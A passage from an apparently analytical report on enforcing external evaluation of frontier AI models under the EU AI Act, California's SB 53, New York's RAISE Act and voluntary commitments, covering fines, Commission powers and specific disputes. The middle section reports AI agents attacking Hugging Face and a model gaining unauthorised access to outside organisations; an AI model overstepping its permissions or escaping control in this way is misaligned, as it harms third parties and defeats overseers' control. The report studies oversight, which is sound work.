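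Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for the report in confidence by 11 December. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but not for withholding it from a committee that has to scrutinise the industry. Anthropic's stated worry about helping other developers is a much weaker reason to refuse this second request, unless it expects the committee to leak the report. In the US, Mowshowitz has endorsed a suggestion that Congress subpoena the company.

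## What happens when a developer does not comply

The European Commission can fine a developer for breaking the AI Act. California's attorney general can seek penalties for breaches of SB 53, and New York's will be able to do the same under the RAISE Act from January 2027. None of these laws makes the lack of an outside evaluator an offence in itself. The Seoul commitments and the testing agreements carry no announced penalties, so a developer that ignores them mainly risks its reputation and its relations with governments.

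### The legal force of the Code

The Commission can't fine a signatory merely for departing from the Code, because the Code is voluntary and fines are for infringing the AI Act. A signatory that skipped an outside evaluator without qualifying for an exemption could still satisfy the Act if its other testing was good enough. But according to the Code's opening pages, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act either. A signatory could use outside evaluators for every risk and still break the law by protecting its model poorly against theft.

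The Code still carries weight in practice. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the official guidelines for model providers, the Commission will focus its enforcement against signatories on whether they adhere to the Code. The Commission describes these guidelines as non-binding but says they will guide enforcement. If a signatory skips an outside evaluation without a valid exemption, officials therefore have an obvious place to start enforcement.

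### Can a developer outside the Code do without outside evaluators?

A developer that does not use external evaluators can probably still comply with the EU AI Act if it can show that its own testing was adequate. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* quotes the binding duty, which is to evaluate the model with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", whoever does the work. The European Commission's *Recital 114* mentions "internal or independent external testing", as appropriate. Recitals aren't binding on their own, but courts use them to interpret the articles, and the word "or" is hard to read as requiring external testing.

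A developer that follows neither the Code nor a harmonised standard must still demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", and the Commission assesses whether they are adequate. Its guidelines suggest that the developer compare its measures with the Code's and explain the gaps. Under that approach, a company with no outside evaluators would have to explain their absence for every major risk.

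The other argument is that outside evaluation has become part of the state of the art, since leading developers use it. This argument is weaker, because Article 55 uses "state of the art" to describe protocols and tools, and an in-house team can use the same tools. But the words "as appropriate" in the recital could help the Commission. In-house testing is easier to defend for a cyber test that officials can rerun than for a loss-of-control test, where the testers' choice of scenarios may determine the result.

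A developer that has not signed the Code and uses no external evaluators would still have a respectable case under Article 55 if its testing team were separate from its product staff, had two months to work and kept complete records. A similar developer that asked three engineers to test the model in the week before launch would struggle to show that its testing was adequate. Meta is the obvious test case because it has declined to sign the Code, though it may well use external evaluators anyway.

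### The Commission's powers

Suppose the Commission doubts the in-house results of a developer outside the Code. Since 2 August 2026 it has had four main tools:

1. **Information requests.** Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, it can demand the developer's documentation and anything else it needs to assess compliance. The request must state a deadline and the fines for misleading answers.
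2. **Its own evaluation.** Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office can test the model if that information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.
3. **Corrective measures.** Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, it can request safeguards if its evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk. It can also request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
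4. **Fines.** Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, it can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission can fine a developer without first using all its other enforcement powers. It can impose a fine for an intentional or negligent breach of the Act, and also for failing to answer a request, giving misleading information, refusing access to the model or ignoring a corrective measure.

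#### Access and appointed experts

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, sets detailed rules for these evaluations. The Commission can ask for the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it and every level of access that the developer's employees have. It can also require the developer to switch off logging that would reveal what the testers did. This access is deeper than any the Code guarantees an outside evaluator, and a developer that refuses risks a fine.

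When the Commission judges whether the experts it appoints for testing are independent, it must consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources, and any contracts with the developer or its competitors over at least the previous 12 months. A consultant who worked for a rival six months earlier could pass the Code's independence test, which doesn't cover ties to rivals, but might fail the Commission's. The developer can object to an expert, but the Commission makes the appointment.

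The AI Office needs enough staff to use these powers. Agence Europe reported before the powers took effect that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. The new rules allow a standing list of experts, which would let the office carry out more evaluations than its own staff could. The office also has a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, which can alert it to risks, and a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford University, whose role includes model testing. It has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). An employee could use it to report that a developer had misdescribed an outside test.

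#### A gap in the power to order compliance

Article 93 lets the Commission request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as documentation, copyright and authorised representatives. It doesn't mention Article 55, which requires model evaluations. The Commission therefore has no express power to order a developer to do those evaluations or to hire an outsider to do them.

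The European Commission can fine a developer for breaching Article 55 of the EU AI Act. It can also test the model itself and then request safeguards, or hold a "structured dialogue" in which the developer may offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding. A developer could offer to bring in independent evaluators for its next model, but the Commission would have to accept this as a measure to mitigate a systemic risk.

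#### How long a case takes

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. It must consider how serious the infringement was, how long it lasted and what the developer had promised under a code of practice. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission must impose any fine within five years of the infringement, or within five years of its end if it was continuing, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

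In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures before opening formal proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage and the developer appears to have broken the Act. These measures can include keeping a model off the market. A developer might argue in court that procedural rules can't create so strong a power, though Article 93 already provides for restricting a model.

The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act in force since 27 July 2026, leaves the fines for model developers unchanged but widens the AI Office's role. According to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026), the office now has exclusive responsibility for AI systems whose developer also built the underlying model, so it can examine both a chatbot and the model behind it.

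### Enforcement in the EU so far

External evaluation was among the first subjects the AI Office asked developers about. Its August 2026 requests covered how much access developers give external evaluators and how they respond to outside safety recommendations, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request before it considers a fine, according to the same article.

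The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reports that more than 30 companies received requests, but Euractiv's account links that number to questions about copyright. The safety questions went to some developers of the most advanced models. All of these requests are a preliminary step and may not lead to a formal investigation.

Asked on 11 September about the OpenAI agents that had attacked Hugging Face, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not previously raised a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents.

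That incident has led to what may become the first important case. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that the Commission is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, one of whose models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had voluntarily supplied documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

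Lawyers quoted on the case argue that the Act's research exemption covers such testing. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. But Article 55 requires developers to address risks that "may stem from the development" of a model, which would mean little if everything before release were exempt. One way to reconcile the two provisions is that a company must manage development risks for a model it later sells, but the Act does not cover a model it never sells. On that reading, the outcome would depend partly on which model escaped and whether the company put it on the EU market.

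The Commission does not appear to have fined any developer of a general-purpose model as of early December 2026. Four months is a short time for a case that requires evidence, preliminary findings and the developer's reply, so the absence of fines is weak evidence of how strict the AI Office will be.

### Penalties in California and New York

Under SB 53, a large developer is liable for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on how serious the violation is. The law makes four kinds of failure punishable:

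- failing to publish or send a required document, such as the transparency report;
- making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, its management or compliance with the developer's own framework;
- failing to report a critical safety incident;
- failing to follow the developer's own framework.

Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties, so a customer or a rejected evaluator can't. Employees can bring their own cases if their employer breaks the whistleblower rules. A false statement isn't a violation if it was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances.

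A developer that uses no outside evaluators and reports this accurately has committed none of the four violations. It could be liable if it claimed an outside test that never took place, or if it released a model without an outside test that its framework promised. Liability for breaking a framework gives voluntary promises some legal force, but it also encourages companies to draft cautiously, because it is almost impossible to breach a framework that says the company "may" consult outsiders. A company can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change.

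New York's RAISE Act sets maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 set them at $10 million and $30 million, and some summaries still repeat those figures, but amendments signed in March 2026 reduced them. The punishable failures are much the same as in California, and in both states the attorney general sues.

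New York's new oversight office will supervise developers more continuously than any body does under SB 53. It will report each year and have some power to make rules. It could use that power to require more detail about outside evaluators, such as their names and the length of their tests, although a developer might object that a rule can't add a duty the legislature left out.

#### An accusation against OpenAI

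The best-known accusation under SB 53 came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune reported that OpenAI had rated the model as a high cyber risk. The group argued that the framework required extra safeguards against the model acting contrary to its developer's intentions. OpenAI replied that those safeguards were needed only if a model also had long-range autonomy, which it believed this one lacked, but conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

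The attorney general doesn't appear to have sued over it or brought any other penalty case under SB 53. The dispute shows how hard the fourth kind of violation can be to prove, because the company wrote the rule and can offer a plausible reading of its own ambiguous sentence. A promise to give a specific number of independent evaluators four weeks with each new model would be much easier to enforce, which is one reason a company's lawyers might advise against it.

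### Federal attempts to override state law

The state penalties would disappear if Congress overrode the laws that impose them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, and an attempt that winter to attach pre-emption to the annual defence bill also failed. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In March 2026 the White House sent Congress recommendations for a national framework that would displace many state rules, but Congress has not agreed on one.

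An executive order can't repeal a state law, so without legislation the administration needs to persuade a court. The order suggests arguing, among other grounds, that state AI laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. The Supreme Court made that argument harder to win in 2023, when it upheld a California law on the sale of pork that mostly affected farmers in other states. A free-speech challenge may be more promising. A federal appeals court ruled in 2024 that California probably could not force social media companies to report how they define and moderate certain kinds of content. SB 53 also requires reports, but they concern a company's safety practices rather than its views on controversial speech. Courts have usually given states more freedom to require factual disclosures about products.

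A federal law could also replace the state rules with stricter ones, such as compulsory outside testing. The effect of pre-emption on external evaluation therefore depends on what Congress puts in place of the state laws.

### The penalties for a developer with $20 billion in turnover

For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum EU fine is 3% of revenue, or $600 million. The percentage applies because $600 million is far above €15 million at any likely exchange rate. The table compares this fine with the penalty for one violation in each state, and shows how long the developer would take to earn each amount if its revenue arrived evenly through the year.

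| Law | Highest penalty | Share of turnover | Time to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | $600 million | 3% | 11 days |
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | 0.005% | 26 minutes |
| RAISE Act, first violation | $1 million | 0.005% | 26 minutes |
| RAISE Act, later violation | $3 million | 0.015% | 79 minutes |

California's attorney general would have to prove 600 violations and obtain the maximum penalty for each to match the EU figure. A real case would more likely involve a handful. A developer that published no transparency report, made a false statement about its framework and broke that framework might face $3 million in penalties for three violations.

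Suppose the developer has promised a four-week outside test in its framework and expects the delay to cost it $30 million in sales. Considering only the money, it would save $29 million by skipping the test and paying California's maximum penalty of $1 million for a single violation. In the EU, a 5% chance of the maximum fine of $600 million would cancel the $30 million saving. The Commission would rarely impose the maximum for one missing test, though. If the likely fine were $60 million, the chance of being fined would have to reach 50%.

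The gap is narrower for smaller companies. The EU maximum is €15 million for developers with turnover below €500 million, so a developer just above the states' $500 million revenue threshold faces an EU maximum only about 15 to 20 times California's. A violation can also cost a developer more than the penalty. A lawsuit can expose internal documents, and business customers may leave a supplier that a state has accused of lying about safety. These costs could easily exceed $1 million, but they depend on somebody noticing the violation and suing.

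### Google and the Seoul commitments

The Seoul text contains no sanction and names no body to hear complaints. Its clearest test so far is Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google released to the public on 25 March 2025 and described as experimental. Google published a short model card, a document about the model and its safety tests, 22 days after the release, and more detail later.

In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians from several parties accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises. In an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI and reported by TIME, they objected that the public had been using a model before Google explained how it had tested it. They asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, and to identify its external testers.

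Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made in Seoul. It said its models went through rigorous safety checks, and that the UK institute and other third parties had tested Gemini 2.5. The reply doesn't establish whether this outside testing took place before the release.

The parliamentarians could fairly complain that Google had broken the spirit of the commitments, but it is harder to prove that Google broke their wording, because the Seoul text sets no deadline for publishing anything and doesn't define deployment. Google had earlier explained the missing model card by saying the release was experimental, and it could decide for itself whether that was a good reason.

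Today, the same conduct could cost a large developer up to $1 million in California, because a public experiment would probably count as deployment under SB 53, making the transparency report 22 days late. If the model went on the EU market, a signatory would also have to meet the Code's deadline for the Model Report.

#### Studies of whether companies keep their promises

No study appears to have tested every company's conduct against every Seoul promise, but *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Lily Stelling and colleagues, comes closest. It grades the safety frameworks that twelve companies published after the summit, using 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The companies scored between 8% and 35%. More than twelve had promised a framework, so several had apparently missed the deadline.

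The twelve may have kept their commitments despite their low scores, because the criteria require much more than the Seoul text, which a company can satisfy by doing little. Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025) measured compliance more directly in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, a study of sixteen companies and an earlier set of American pledges. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was about half. The study counted only public evidence, so a company that kept a promise privately would have received too low a score.

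### Can consumer law punish a broken promise?

In principle, a public promise about safety can become legally enforceable because consumer law forbids companies to mislead their customers. In the US, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a statement that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers and matters to their decisions. The FTC has often used this power against companies that broke their own privacy policies. Facebook, the best-known example, settled charges of deceiving users in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating the resulting order.

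The Facebook case also shows the limits of this route, because the $5 billion penalty was for violating an order and came seven years after the original settlement. The FTC generally can't impose a civil penalty for a first deceptive statement of this kind, so a developer that misrepresented an outside test might at first receive only an order to stop. State consumer laws can add penalties sooner, but whoever brings the case would still have to show that the promise mattered to customers.

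EU law addresses this kind of promise more directly. Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, breaking a code of conduct can count as misleading if three conditions hold. The commitment must be firm and verifiable rather than aspirational, the company must have told consumers that it was bound by the code, and the breach must be likely to affect consumers' decisions. Most of the Seoul text on outside evaluation fails the first condition, because it is hard to verify whether a company "considered" an outside result "as appropriate".

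If a developer advertised that three independent laboratories had tested a model before release, and none had, regulators in Europe and the United States would have a reasonable case. Consumer law can therefore punish a false statement about testing, but it is much less likely to punish a company that tested too little after promising only to consider testing. A company that makes a vague promise gets most of the publicity that a precise one would bring, with little of the legal risk.

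### Testing agreements and voluntary access

The consequences of breaking a testing agreement in the US are hard to judge, because the centre's agreements are largely unpublished and NIST mentions no penalties in its announcements. The UK's memoranda aren't binding, and the federal framework under Executive Order 14409 gives officials no power to block a release. The export controls on Anthropic's models put pressure on the company, but they weren't a penalty for refusing a test.

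Supporters of voluntary access can point out that the US centre had completed more than 40 evaluations before the Commission could demand access to any model. Companies that cooperate willingly can also offer engineers, early versions and informal explanations that a legal demand might not produce, because a company that expects a fine has reason to let its lawyers answer every question.

That comparison makes the voluntary system look somewhat better than it should, because the system has had years longer to produce results. It also leaves out private evaluations that companies commission to follow the Code, which nobody has counted. And companies may have granted some voluntary access largely because they could soon be compelled to. In May 2026 OpenAI offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5, while Anthropic had not yet agreed to provide Mythos, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission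 has welcomed OpenAI’s intention to give it access to GPT-5.5* (2026). Around that time, the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, pointed out that access would become mandatory in August where necessary. Brussels announced ENISA's access to Mythos 5 five weeks after the powers took effect. That timing suggests the powers may have helped, though the talks had begun months earlier.

The two responses to Brussels in May also show that a voluntary system can't compel developers to provide access. One company made an offer, the other delayed, and the Commission could only wait. The UK institute was in the same position when Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. Completing 40 evaluations doesn't give an institute the right to test the next model. The Commission has had that right since August, but it has not announced an evaluation under Article 92, so nobody yet knows how well compulsory testing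 works when a developer resists.
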